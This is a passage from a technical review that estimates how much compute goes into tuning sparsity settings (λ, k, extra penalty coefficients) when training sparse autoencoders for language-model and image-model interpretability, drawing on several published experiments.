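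So a search for λ might take two pilot runs for each SAE a team keeps. The next table multiplies this by the number of layers, sites and dictionary widths. Its figures are illustrative and assume 8 billion tokens per finished SAE, as in the JumpReLU paper. The second row also uses that paper's three layers and three sites.

| Illustrative project | SAEs kept | Pilot runs | Tokens for full-length pilots | Tokens for pilots of 2 billion each |
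|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 site, 1 width | 1 | 2 | 16 billion | 4 billion |
| 3 layers, 3 sites, 1 width | 9 | 18 | 144 billion | 36 billion |
| 3 layers, 3 sites, 3 widths | 27 | 54 | 432 billion | 108 billion |
| 20 layers, 3 sites, 3 widths | 180 | 360 | 2.9 trillion | 720 billion |

Full-length pilots account for two thirds of all SAE training tokens, and shorter ones for a third. BatchTopK would avoid all of them. The saving is modest for a single SAE, but for a large set the pilots could easily be the biggest item in the budget. The two pilots for each SAE can run in parallel on the same activations, so the search roughly doubles the waiting time instead of tripling it.

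The real number could be higher or lower. A team that copies λ from a very similar project may hit its target on the first attempt, but if the first two guesses both land far from the target, the team has to extrapolate a long way and will probably need a fourth run. Pilots also add proportionally fewer runs when a team wants several sparsity levels. With three targets at each location, the same two pilots serve all three, so the team needs five runs per location instead of three. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, two pilots for each language model would have added 4 runs to the 24 whose results they plot.

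Like TopK, BatchTopK saves little when a team wants a whole curve and doesn't mind exactly where the points fall, because such a study needs no pilot runs. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues evaluated 154 SAEs for automated interpretability, covering three methods at nine locations with five or six sparsity levels each.

### A penalty with a target

DeepMind's JumpReLU paper also offers a way to aim for a particular L0 without giving up the penalty. It replaces the usual count of active latents with a penalty on the distance from the target:

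$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert_0}{L^*}-1\right)^2 .$$

The same substitute gradients that train the thresholds under the ordinary penalty also work here. If the code averages the number of active latents over the batch before squaring, one more active latent per token adds about

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L^*}\left(\frac{L0}{L^*}-1\right)$$

to the loss. This price is positive when L0 is above the target, so training raises the thresholds. Below the target it is negative, and training lowers them to activate more latents.

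At the target itself the price is zero. But an additional latent usually still improves the reconstruction a little, so training should settle slightly above the target, where the price equals that improvement. If $b$ is the reduction in squared error from a latent that barely passes its threshold, the relative overshoot is

$$\frac{L0}{L^*}-1 = \frac{b\,L^*}{2\lambda}.$$

Suppose the activations have a mean squared length of 1, the target is 50 and $b$ is 0.001. With λ = 1, L0 settles at about 51. With λ = 0.1, it settles at no more than about 62, since $b$ shrinks as more latents become active. The slopes estimated above imply that, under the ordinary penalty, a tenfold change in λ would change L0 by a factor of three to seven. Here λ controls how closely L0 matches the target, so a rough value is enough.

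Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this loss with λ = 1 on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs reconstructed about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, and their final L0 values were close to the targets. The paper shows this only in a plot, without numbers for the remaining error, and covers only this location.

A team that copies the method could get two details wrong. The first is the value of λ, which depends on the scale of the activations, as it does under the ordinary JumpReLU penalty. For activations with a typical length of 28, λ would have to be about 800 to give the same accuracy as λ = 1 at length 1. The second is the order of averaging and squaring. As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so with a target of 50, a token with 30 active latents and one with 70 each add 0.16λ to the loss, even though their average meets the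 target. This would push every token towards the same count, which is the restriction that JumpReLU and BatchTopK are meant to avoid. Averaging the counts over the batch before squaring removes that pressure.

### Adjusting λ during the run

*SynthSAEBench* keeps the ordinary penalty and changes its coefficient while training is under way. The researchers needed L1 and JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0 as their BatchTopK SAEs, so they wrote a controller that multiplies λ by a factor $m$. After every batch, it goes through these steps:

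1. It measures the batch's L0 and updates a running average, $\bar{\ell}$, that gives the new measurement a weight of 1%. This smooths the measurement over roughly the last 100 batches.
2. It updates a second running average, which tracks how fast $\bar{\ell}$ is rising or falling. New values get a weight of 5%.
3. It checks whether L0 is moving towards the target $\ell^*$. If so, it sets the gain $g$ to 0.01 to avoid overshooting. Otherwise $g$ is 1.
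4. It calculates the size of the adjustment:

$$\Delta = 0.0003\,g\,\tanh\!\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell}-\ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right).$$

5. It multiplies $m$ by $1+\Delta$ if L0 is too high or by $1-\Delta$ if L0 is too low, keeps $m$ between 0.01 and 100, and uses the new value for the next batch.

Suppose the target is 25 and L0 is stuck at 50. The tanh is then almost exactly 1, so $m$ grows by 0.03% per batch and doubles in about 2,300 batches, or 1% of the benchmark's standard run. Once L0 starts to fall, $m$ grows 100 times more slowly, and doubling it would take longer than the entire run. The controller therefore keeps the penalty nearly constant while L0 is falling, and raises it at the faster rate again if L0 stalls above the target.

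In principle this should be more accurate than DeepMind's target loss, which pushes towards sparsity only when L0 is above the target. The controller stores the required pressure in $m$ and can keep adjusting it until the error is gone, a method called integral control. *SynthSAEBench* describes the resulting L0 values as precisely matched, but its account of the controller gives no figures for the error. It also doesn't compare an SAE trained this way with one trained at a constant λ that gives the same L0, so it is hard to tell whether the changing penalty affects quality.

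The controller has seven constants: two smoothing weights, the maximum step size, the reduced gain, the factor of 10 inside the tanh, and the two limits on $m$. It also needs a starting λ, which was 1.0 for JumpReLU. The L1 SAEs have another setting, because their coefficient rises linearly over the first third of the run before the controller takes over. The researchers don't report how many runs it took to choose these values, but they list one set of constants for both methods and every target from 15 to 45. Most of the constants work with relative errors, so they should carry over to other activation scales better than λ does.

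Within the benchmark, the controller saves little compute. Training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, so two pilot runs would take 30 to 40 minutes. Its main advantage there is a cleaner comparison, since it steers the runs for all five random seeds at each target toward the same L0. With L0 matched, JumpReLU and BatchTopK detected the known features almost equally well when about 20 or 25 latents were active. A team choosing between them could reasonably pick whichever is easier to tune.

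The controller can only help if L0 responds to λ. Users of DeepMind's JumpReLU recipe have reported that L0 barely moved for the first billion tokens. There, with batches of 4,096 tokens, $m$ would reach its upper limit of 100 after about 63 million tokens and stay there. When the thresholds began to move, the penalty might be far too strong, and L0 could fall well below the target before the controller corrected it. An automatic λ may therefore work only if the bandwidth and initial threshold suit the data, as they did in *SynthSAEBench*.

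### Losing control under noise

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) gives an example of a target loss missing its target by a wide margin. A variational SAE adds random noise to the latents' scores before selecting the active ones. Baker and Li hoped this would make the SAE learn more general features, and tested it with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Their JumpReLU version, like DeepMind's, used a squared penalty on the distance from a target L0, which they set to 256. The table shows L0 for JumpReLU and the share of variance that each method's reconstructions explained.

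| Noise (standard deviation) | JumpReLU L0 | Variance explained, JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 269.5 | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.08 | 269.0 | 77% | 72% | 74% |
| 0.14 | 268.1 | 71% | 61% | 62% |
| 0.22 | 331.4 | 63% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.37 | 202.7 | 47% | 35% | 36% |
| 0.61 | 121.7 | 34% | 25% | 25% |

Without noise, L0 was 5% above the target, in the direction the overshoot formula predicts. Moderate noise raised it to 30% above, and strong noise reduced it to less than half the target. The rows with noise each average 13 runs, and L0 varied too little between random seeds for chance to explain the misses. Baker and Li attribute the low values to noise pushing scores below their thresholds faster than the sparsity loss could lower the thresholds.

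An SAE can match its target L0 and still be a failed run. TopK and BatchTopK kept an average of 256 latents throughout, because they select a fixed number whatever the scores are. But with the strongest noise, TopK explained only a quarter of the variance, and two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped barely more than random sets would. JumpReLU explained more variance than either of them at every noise level they shared, even where it used fewer than half as many latents.

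These results are probably weak evidence about ordinary SAEs, which don't add noise to the scores. The experiments also used a one-layer language model and lasted only 10,000 steps, or about 10 million tokens. JumpReLU thresholds can take far longer than that to settle, so longer runs might have brought L0 closer to the target. The *SynthSAEBench* controller might not have done better at the strongest noise levels, because when L0 is too low it can only weaken the penalty, whereas the target loss rewards additional latents.

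### An untuned coefficient and a tuned k

Applied researchers have adopted the argument that BatchTopK needs less tuning. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a neural network that designs molecules by assembling them from purchasable ingredients. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 1,024 latents on its internal representations of 32,054 molecules. With $k=64$, the average number of active latents was 64.000 for all five random seeds, and they note that "no ℓ1 coefficient is tuned".

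This is true of the SAE they chose, but they ran a sweep to choose it. According to an appendix, they first tried L1 and BatchTopK SAEs with dictionaries of 1,024 and 2,048 latents. L1 coefficients between 0.001 and 0.01 left more than 500 latents active, which they considered too many to be useful. BatchTopK with $k$ set to 8 or 16 gave exactly the sparsity they requested, but 85% to 97% of the latents were dead. They settled on $k = 64$ as a compromise between accurate reconstruction, sparsity and few dead latents.

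BatchTopK still made the search easier. The L1 runs missed the useful range of L0, so their results mainly showed that λ had to be higher. Each BatchTopK run tested the sparsity level the researchers had chosen. But they had to compare several values of $k$, and the runs at 8 and 16 count towards the tuning compute just as runs with an unsuitable λ would. A S and colleagues don't report the total number of runs. The compute was probably small, since 50 passes over the training molecules amount to 1.4 million examples, about 1/700 of the tokens in one of Bussmann and colleagues' runs.

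The low values of $k$ may not have been the only cause of the dead latents. Only 0.6% of latents were dead in the final SAEs, which were trained with dead latents restarted every ten passes through the data. In an earlier internal analysis, about 54% were dead, and A S and colleagues credit the improvement to applying the restarts correctly. They don't say whether restarts were working in the runs with $k$ at 8 and 16. If they weren't, those values might have been usable, and ruling them out would take more runs.

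## Choosing k, and the coefficients added back to TopK

TopK and BatchTopK let a team set L0 exactly, but the team still has to choose the value. Most papers treat this as a free choice and let readers pick a point on the sparsity–reconstruction curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct L0, that SAEs trained below it learn the wrong latents, and that most SAEs in use today are below it. If so, choosing k requires its own search. Some newer versions of TopK also add penalties to the loss, each with a coefficient to tune.

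### A toy model with a known answer

Nobody knows which features a real language model uses, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with synthetic data. Each feature is a direction at right angles to all the others, and each data point is the sum of its active features. The true L0 is the average number of active features per data point, and the correct dictionary is an SAE whose latents match the features exactly.

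The smallest version has five features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, feature 0, tends to be active when the other four are. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each contained some of feature 0, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When feature 0 instead tended to be inactive while the others were active, their latents contained a negative component of it. When feature 0 was uncorrelated with the others, the latents did not mix features.

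Negative mixing could be a serious problem in language, where most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger model has 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The stated probabilities add up to about 9.9, so one of the figures seems slightly off. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected.

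The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0. Training therefore favors the mixed latents, as does comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a fixed, low L0.

This casts some doubt on earlier comparisons between methods. Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B only up to an L0 of 64, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for the same layer is 200 to 250. BatchTopK might have had lower error in those tests partly because it is better at mixing features.

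### Why a low L0 rewards mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary can't minimize the error when L0 is too low. Their simplest case has two features of strength 1 and an SAE that can use only one latent per token. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens and with feature 2 on another 40%.

If the active latent represents feature 1 exactly, it reconstructs the first group of tokens perfectly. On the second group it misses feature 2 completely, for an error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. If the latent instead points in a direction that is 0.6 parts feature 1 and 0.4 parts feature 2, its error is about 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, and the average falls to 0.154.

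A second theorem covers any number of features. It concerns adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of another feature $j$ to the latent for feature $i$. This reduces the error when both features are active but TopK doesn't select latent $j$, because latent $i$ now reconstructs part of feature $j$, but it increases the error when feature $j$ is absent or latent $j$ is already selected. With features of strength 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error falls by 0.20 on a token of the first kind and rises by 0.01 to 0.02 on the others.

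For small $\epsilon$ the benefit is proportional to $\epsilon$ and the harm only to $\epsilon^2$, so a small enough amount of mixing always pays. At $\epsilon = 0$ the slope of the average error is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is active but left out, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. The slope is negative whenever $A$ can happen at all, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

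The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It predicts positive mixing for any two features that ever occur together, but the small toy model showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. A bias can add the average amount of a missing feature to every token. Latent $i$ then only has to correct for feature $j$ being more or less common than usual when latent $i$ fires, and that correction has the same sign as the correlation.

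The theorem also implies that an ordinary TopK SAE may mix features even when k equals the true L0. Event $A$ can happen whenever a token has more than k active features, and many tokens will if k equals the average number. Unlike BatchTopK, TopK can't give those tokens extra latents. Raising k to cover the tokens with the most active features would force TopK to use unnecessary latents on the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, though they expect their BatchTopK results to apply to it.

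### Starting too low and starting too high

Correcting a rough guess for k during training may not work if the guess was too low. In the 50-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

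Their explanation is that a low L0 pushes the latents towards mixtures that reconstruct well, and these remain a local minimum after L0 rises. Small changes to the latents then increase the error, even though a very different set of latents would have a lower error. An L0 that is too high doesn't push the latents in this way, so they can still move to the correct solution once L0 falls.

The SAE that started low was at a disadvantage in this test, since 2 is less than a fifth of the true value, while 20 is less than twice it. A very high L0 can also do a lot of damage, as Bal's toy experiments with a k of 13 showed. The final 5,000 steps may also have been too few for the SAE to recover fully. Still, the result favors schedules that start with many active latents and reduce the number gradually, as Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe does. It also suggests caution with automatic controllers that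 might let L0 fall below its target for a while, because the SAE may not recover when L0 rises again.

### Measuring mixing from the decoder

In a real language model there is no correct dictionary to compare with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at how similar the decoder directions are to one another. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions will overlap more than they should. For an SAE with $M$ latents and decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$, the measure is

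$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\cos(d_i, d_j)\bigr| .$$

This is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. If two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared feature and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so mixing raises the average.

In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near the true L0 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common ones. A narrow SAE therefore needs a lower L0 than a wide one, so a k that suits one width may not suit another.

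The measure is better at detecting heavy mixing than slight mixing. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent also contained a 10% component of one shared feature, the average would rise only to about 0.019, while a 30% component would raise it to about 0.09. Real mixing involves many features, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest why $c_{dec}$ might rise steeply when L0 is far too low and stay nearly flat over a wide range above that.

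Calculating $c_{dec}$ takes very little compute. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs of latents, but a single matrix multiplication covers them all, with about as much arithmetic as training the SAE on 5,000 or 6,000 tokens. Nearly all the compute goes into training the SAEs being compared.

### Tests on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds at every L0. To measure quality without depending on the decoder's geometry, they also used sparse probing, on a benchmark of over 100 tasks. In each task, a simple classifier has to detect a concept from a small number of latents, so an SAE whose latents each represent one concept should do well.

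On Llama, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, much as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat part. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of around 200, just above the sharp rise, where probing performance peaked.

The agreement with probing is encouraging, but it supports choosing L0 at the elbow of the $c_{dec}$ curve, whereas the toy model had suggested using the minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, the L0 with the lowest $c_{dec}$ differs from the one with the best probing score. Finding an elbow also takes more judgement than finding a minimum.

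They also trained SAEs on 1 billion tokens each from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. F1 scores for probing with 16 latents ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A badly chosen L0 therefore lowered the score by a few hundredths, a noticeable loss but much milder than in the toy model at an L0 of 5, where no latent was correct.

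Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded from a cursory search of public SAEs that an L0 below 100 is very common and that most SAEs are too sparse. The evidence covers a few layers of two small models, so the conclusion is plausible for similar SAEs and much less certain for others. The public SAEs also vary in width, which changes the correct L0.

### How much compute it takes to choose k

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did three runs of 500 million tokens for every L0 they tried, so each L0 took 1.5 billion tokens. They plot the values they tried without listing them. Ten values would take 15 billion tokens for one layer. They write that sweeps at every layer would have been "too prohibitively expensive". Sweeping ten values with three seeds each at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would mean training 780 SAEs on a total of 390 billion tokens.

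A team that only wants a reasonable k doesn't need three seeds. It could try 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 with one run each, and choose the k at the elbow. The table compares the compute this takes with the compute needed to hit an L0 the team has already chosen, assuming 500 million tokens per run.

| Task at one layer | Runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Train BatchTopK with a k copied from elsewhere | 1 | 0.5 billion |
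| Hit a chosen L0 with a sparsity penalty, using two pilot runs | 3 | 1.5 billion |
| Choose k from six values, one seed each | 6 | 3 billion |
| Choose k from ten values, three seeds each | 30 | 15 billion |

BatchTopK avoids the two pilot runs in the second row, but choosing k from six values adds five runs to the first row. In the last row, the search uses 30 times as many tokens as the single run a paper might report.

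A team using a sparsity penalty also has to decide which L0 it wants, so this search isn't a disadvantage of TopK as such. That team can train at six values of λ and keep the SAE with the best $c_{dec}$ and probing scores, without aiming for a particular L0. Fixing k therefore saves almost nothing at the first layer and width a team studies. It saves more if the team can reuse the result, for example by using a k of 200 at neighboring layers without further pilots.

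How far a value of k can be reused is an open question. The elbow was near 200 for one layer each of Gemma and Llama, which suggests that k might transfer between models. But the toy model shows that k should change with the width of the SAE, so a project with three widths may need a separate search for each.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss two other ways to choose L0, neither of which avoids the problem. One is to pick the SAE that gives the shortest overall description of the data, but this requires the SAEs to have nearly equal reconstruction error, so it doesn't work for choosing among L0 values at a fixed width. The other is to add latents to each token until their combined size is close to that of the input. This method has an extra coefficient that may affect L0, and it seems to produce SAEs with far more active latents than most researchers consider practical.

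### When a penalty finds L0 by itself

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the 50-feature experiment with JumpReLU SAEs, using Anthropic's training method. They expected to control L0 through λ, but L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ. By contrast, a BatchTopK SAE set to use 5 latents per token uses 5, even if that ruins every latent. In this experiment a rough guess for λ was enough, so setting λ, the older way to control sparsity, took less searching than setting k.

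The way JumpReLU sets its thresholds may explain why. In the simplest case, a penalty of λ for each active latent puts the threshold near $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Suppose all real features have strengths of at least 3 and any other overlap with a latent is below 1. Then every threshold between 1 and 3 selects the same latents, so any λ from about 1 to 9 gives the same L0. Anthropic's penalty approximates a count of active latents closely enough for similar reasoning to apply.

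A language model may have no such gap between real features and noise. If feature strengths run continuously down to zero, each increase in λ removes a few more latents and L0 never levels off. Bussmann and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B showed no sign of a plateau, but they used DeepMind's version of the method, and their L0 stayed well below the 200 or more where a plateau might be.

On Gemma, JumpReLU has a weaker advantage. At high L0, $c_{dec}$ rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and probing scores were much better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, which can stay near the right value, while a BatchTopK SAE applies the same cutoff to all latents. A team using JumpReLU could therefore choose a λ that leaves L0 somewhat too high and expect only slightly worse results.

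That leaves more room for error in the search over sparsity, but JumpReLU has other settings, including the bandwidth and the coefficient for reviving inactive latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly took these from Anthropic's recommendations. A team that can do the same may well need to try only two or three widely spaced values of λ. The tests on a real model cover only one layer, so skipping this check altogether would be premature.

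### Adjusting L0 during training

The method "currently requires training a sweep over L0", as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put it, and they hope to replace this with a search inside a single run. An appendix describes their first attempt. L0 starts too high, and the procedure repeats the following steps:

1. It changes L0 by a small amount and trains for 100 steps.
2. It measures $c_{dec}$, averaged over the last 10 steps to reduce noise.
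3. It divides the change in $c_{dec}$ by the change in L0 to estimate the slope.
4. It adjusts the slope by 10% of its size, to encourage L0 to keep falling where the curve is flat.
5. It gives the result to the Adam optimizer, which chooses the next change in L0.

Anyone who implements the fourth step should check the sign. The paper's formula subtracts the 10%, but ordinary gradient descent moves against the slope, so this would push L0 up.

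The curve is nearly flat just above the correct L0, so the procedure has little indication of which way to move L0. $c_{dec}$ also takes many steps to respond to a change in L0, and by then L0 may have moved too far. Falling below the correct value is especially bad because it can permanently damage the SAE.

The procedure worked very well in toy models but took a lot of tuning on real language models, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say limits its usefulness. They name five settings that strongly affect it: the starting L0, the size of the adjustment in step 4, the learning rate for L0, and the smallest and largest changes allowed at each step. So far, the automatic search replaces one setting with five. It could still be useful if someone found values for the five that work across many models, as later teams did for the settings of TopK's auxiliary loss.

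The limit on each change also affects how much of a run the search takes up. Going from an L0 of 500 to 200 takes at least 60 rounds, or 6,000 steps, if each change is at most 5, and at least 30,000 steps if each change is at most 1. With batches of 4,096 tokens, a run on 500 million tokens has about 122,000 steps, so the slower search would leave about three quarters of the run for training at the final L0.

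### Whether a model has one correct L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the minimum of $c_{dec}$ can be broad and that it matches probing performance imperfectly, particularly at high L0. They recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong L0 values, alongside other tests when available. They think it is most useful for SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models, where there may be no labelled tasks for probing.

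Their results also raise a more basic doubt. They projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs with different L0 values. Latents that mix many features should overlap, positively or negatively, with almost any input, giving a wide spread of values around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. It was even narrower at 750, but the distribution also had a large bump at high values.

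They interpret this as a sign that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If that is right, no single k suits every latent, and the best compromise depends on which latents matter to the researcher. Cunningham and colleagues' early sweeps are at least consistent with this view, since their curves of error against L0 had no natural stopping point. The toy models have a single correct L0 because their designers chose a fixed list of features. A real model may also have features that don't correspond to straight directions, which the experiments leave out.

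The best k also depends on how a team measures quality. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with various values of k and compared them in several ways:

- For probing, they tested whether a single latent could detect each of 61 known properties of text, such as its sentiment. Larger values of k did better, up to a point.
- They also removed one latent at a time and measured how many of the language model's output scores changed. With larger k, the effects were concentrated on fewer words, which should make a latent easier to understand.
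- In a third test, they tried to predict when each latent fires from short patterns of tokens. Smaller values of k did better, because their latents were easier to describe in this way.

At a k of 512, the first two trends reversed. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 entries, so the SAE was barely sparse at that k. Probing scores were best at an intermediate L0, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found. But a team that wanted latents with simple descriptions would have chosen a lower k than a team that wanted good probes.

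Their test of descriptions has a flaw that matters when k is large. With 2,048 latents and a k of 512, many latents fire on a large share of tokens, so an explanation that predicts they always fire is right most of the time. These SAEs therefore score well on average without being more informative. A team that used this kind of measure to choose k could end up with a useless SAE.

The compute for a sweep over k therefore has to include evaluating each SAE, sometimes in several ways. It is probably better to choose the measure first, based on the SAE's purpose, and accept any k in the range where that measure barely changes.

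### Penalties on top of TopK

TopK's original appeal was partly that it needed no sparsity penalty. *Beyond the Hard Budget* adds one back in its work on image models. It notes that TopK lets unselected latents take any value below the cutoff. For example, a latent for dogs might score fairly high on pictures of cats, as long as it doesn't make the top k.

They tried two penalties on the scores before TopK makes its selection. The first is an L1 penalty on latents that TopK doesn't select, which pushes their scores towards zero without shrinking the selected ones. The second penalizes the ratio of two norms,

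$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_1}{\lVert a\rVert_2},$$

where $a$ is the vector of scores. The ratio is 1 if only one latent has a nonzero score and $\sqrt{n}$ if $n$ latents have equal scores. It doesn't change when all the scores double, so training can't lower it just by making everything smaller.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects for at least one image in the batch. The others receive no gradient from the reconstruction error, so nothing would stop the penalties from killing them. Without this restriction, the number of dead latents in one setup rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

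Each penalty needs a coefficient λ. The researchers searched for it separately for each combination of three image models, two datasets, three values of k (32, 64 and 128) and both penalties, 36 searches in all. In each search, they considered only the λ values that gave reconstruction no worse than ordinary TopK, and kept the one with the best monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. The chosen values range from 0.00008 to 0.02, a factor of 250. Even for one penalty on one image model, they vary by a factor of 7 to 20.

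The next table averages the results over the six combinations of dataset and k for each image model.

| Image model | Score with ordinary TopK | Gain, L1 on unselected latents | Gain, ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.425 | +0.032 | +0.011 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.546 | +0.018 | +0.001 |
| ViT | 0.192 | +0.081 | +0.050 |

Scores for repeated runs differed by about 0.003 or less, so the gains from the first penalty are real. The largest gain was on ViT with ImageNet images and k = 32, where the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474. The ratio penalty did almost nothing for SigLIP2, so searching for its coefficient there would have been wasted effort if monosemanticity were the only goal.

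Lowering k would also have raised the score, without adding a coefficient. On CLIP with ImageNet, lowering k from 64 to 32 raised the score from 0.464 to 0.498 but worsened reconstruction, with variance explained falling from 82% to 78%. Adding the first penalty at k = 64 raised the score to 0.505 and kept variance explained at 82%, so it avoided the tradeoff that came with lowering k.

*Beyond the Hard Budget* lists the coefficients the researchers chose but not the ones they rejected. If they tried five values in each search with one seed, they did 180 runs, 36 of which could also serve as final results. The other 144 would have processed about 6.4 billion image embeddings in total, fewer than the 8 billion tokens in one of DeepMind's JumpReLU runs. For image models of this size, the first penalty seems worth tuning on ViT and CLIP. On SigLIP2, the gain is small enough that many teams could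 reasonably leave the penalty out.

The researchers may not have needed the full set of searches. In the one setup where they plot the effect of λ, the score improved over a broad range of values, so a single λ might give most of the gain in every setup. They don't report results for a shared value. Testing one would take 18 runs per penalty, one for each combination of image model, dataset and k. If the results were good, others could use that λ as a default.

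The ratio penalty also makes a TopK SAE less dependent on the k it was trained with, because the strongest few latents carry more of the information. SAEs trained with the penalty lost less accuracy when the researchers removed latents, and adding extra ones did little harm. A team could then train at one k and adjust the number of active latents afterwards, much as with Multi-TopK, which also has a coefficient to choose. The training value of k still matters with both methods, because the latents form under that limit.

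### Penalizing connections between latents

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for a different purpose, which is to help describe how a model computes one representation from another. Ordinary SAEs describe only what the model represents at one point. The paper trains two TopK SAEs together, one on the input of an MLP layer and one on its output, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents.

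To measure dependence they used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output latent changes when each input latent changes slightly. With 32,000 latents on each side, a full table would have about a billion entries per token. TopK makes the calculation feasible because only k latents are active on each side, leaving at most $k^2$ entries that matter, or 1,024 when k is 32. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,$$

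where $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and output and $J_{ij}$ is an entry of the Jacobian. Dividing by $k^2$ should keep λ on roughly the same scale when k changes, which might save some retuning.

Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different values of λ and plotted the sparsity of the Jacobian against the effect on the language model's predictions. With a small λ, the SAEs behaved like ordinary ones. With λ above 1, quality fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. They found a good compromise at about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M. At these values, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries, predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and the latents were about as easy to interpret.

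On Pythia-70M, training a pair on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for an ordinary SAE. That is only about 9% longer than training two ordinary SAEs separately. Searching for λ adds much more time. At the 300 million tokens used in the main experiments, trying five values would take about 18 hours, while training a single pair takes less than 4.

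The penalty adds a hyperparameter search and slightly worsens the reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues don't present it as a way to do the same job with less compute or more accuracy. The tradeoff is reasonable for a researcher who wants to trace computations, because ordinary TopK SAEs have much denser connections, but someone who only wants to know what a layer represents doesn't need the sparser connections.

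The compute required also depends on whether λ has to be tuned separately for each layer. Farnik and colleagues chose 0.5 for Pythia-410M based on the trade-off at layer 15. They then tested the latents at all the odd-numbered layers, and interpretability scores remained close to those of ordinary SAEs. This suggests that one value can work across layers, although the best balance between a sparse Jacobian and accurate predictions could still differ between them. Trying five values at each of Pythia-410M's 24 layers would take 120 pairs of SAEs, while tuning at one layer and reusing the result would take 28.

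## Large dictionaries and public suites: how many runs stand behind a release

A public suite covers every layer of a language model, usually at several sites and widths, so a careful search for k for each combination would take thousands of runs. Developers therefore use most settings unchanged across the suite. They describe the released SAEs in detail but say much less about the runs that came before.

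### Gemma Scope's compute

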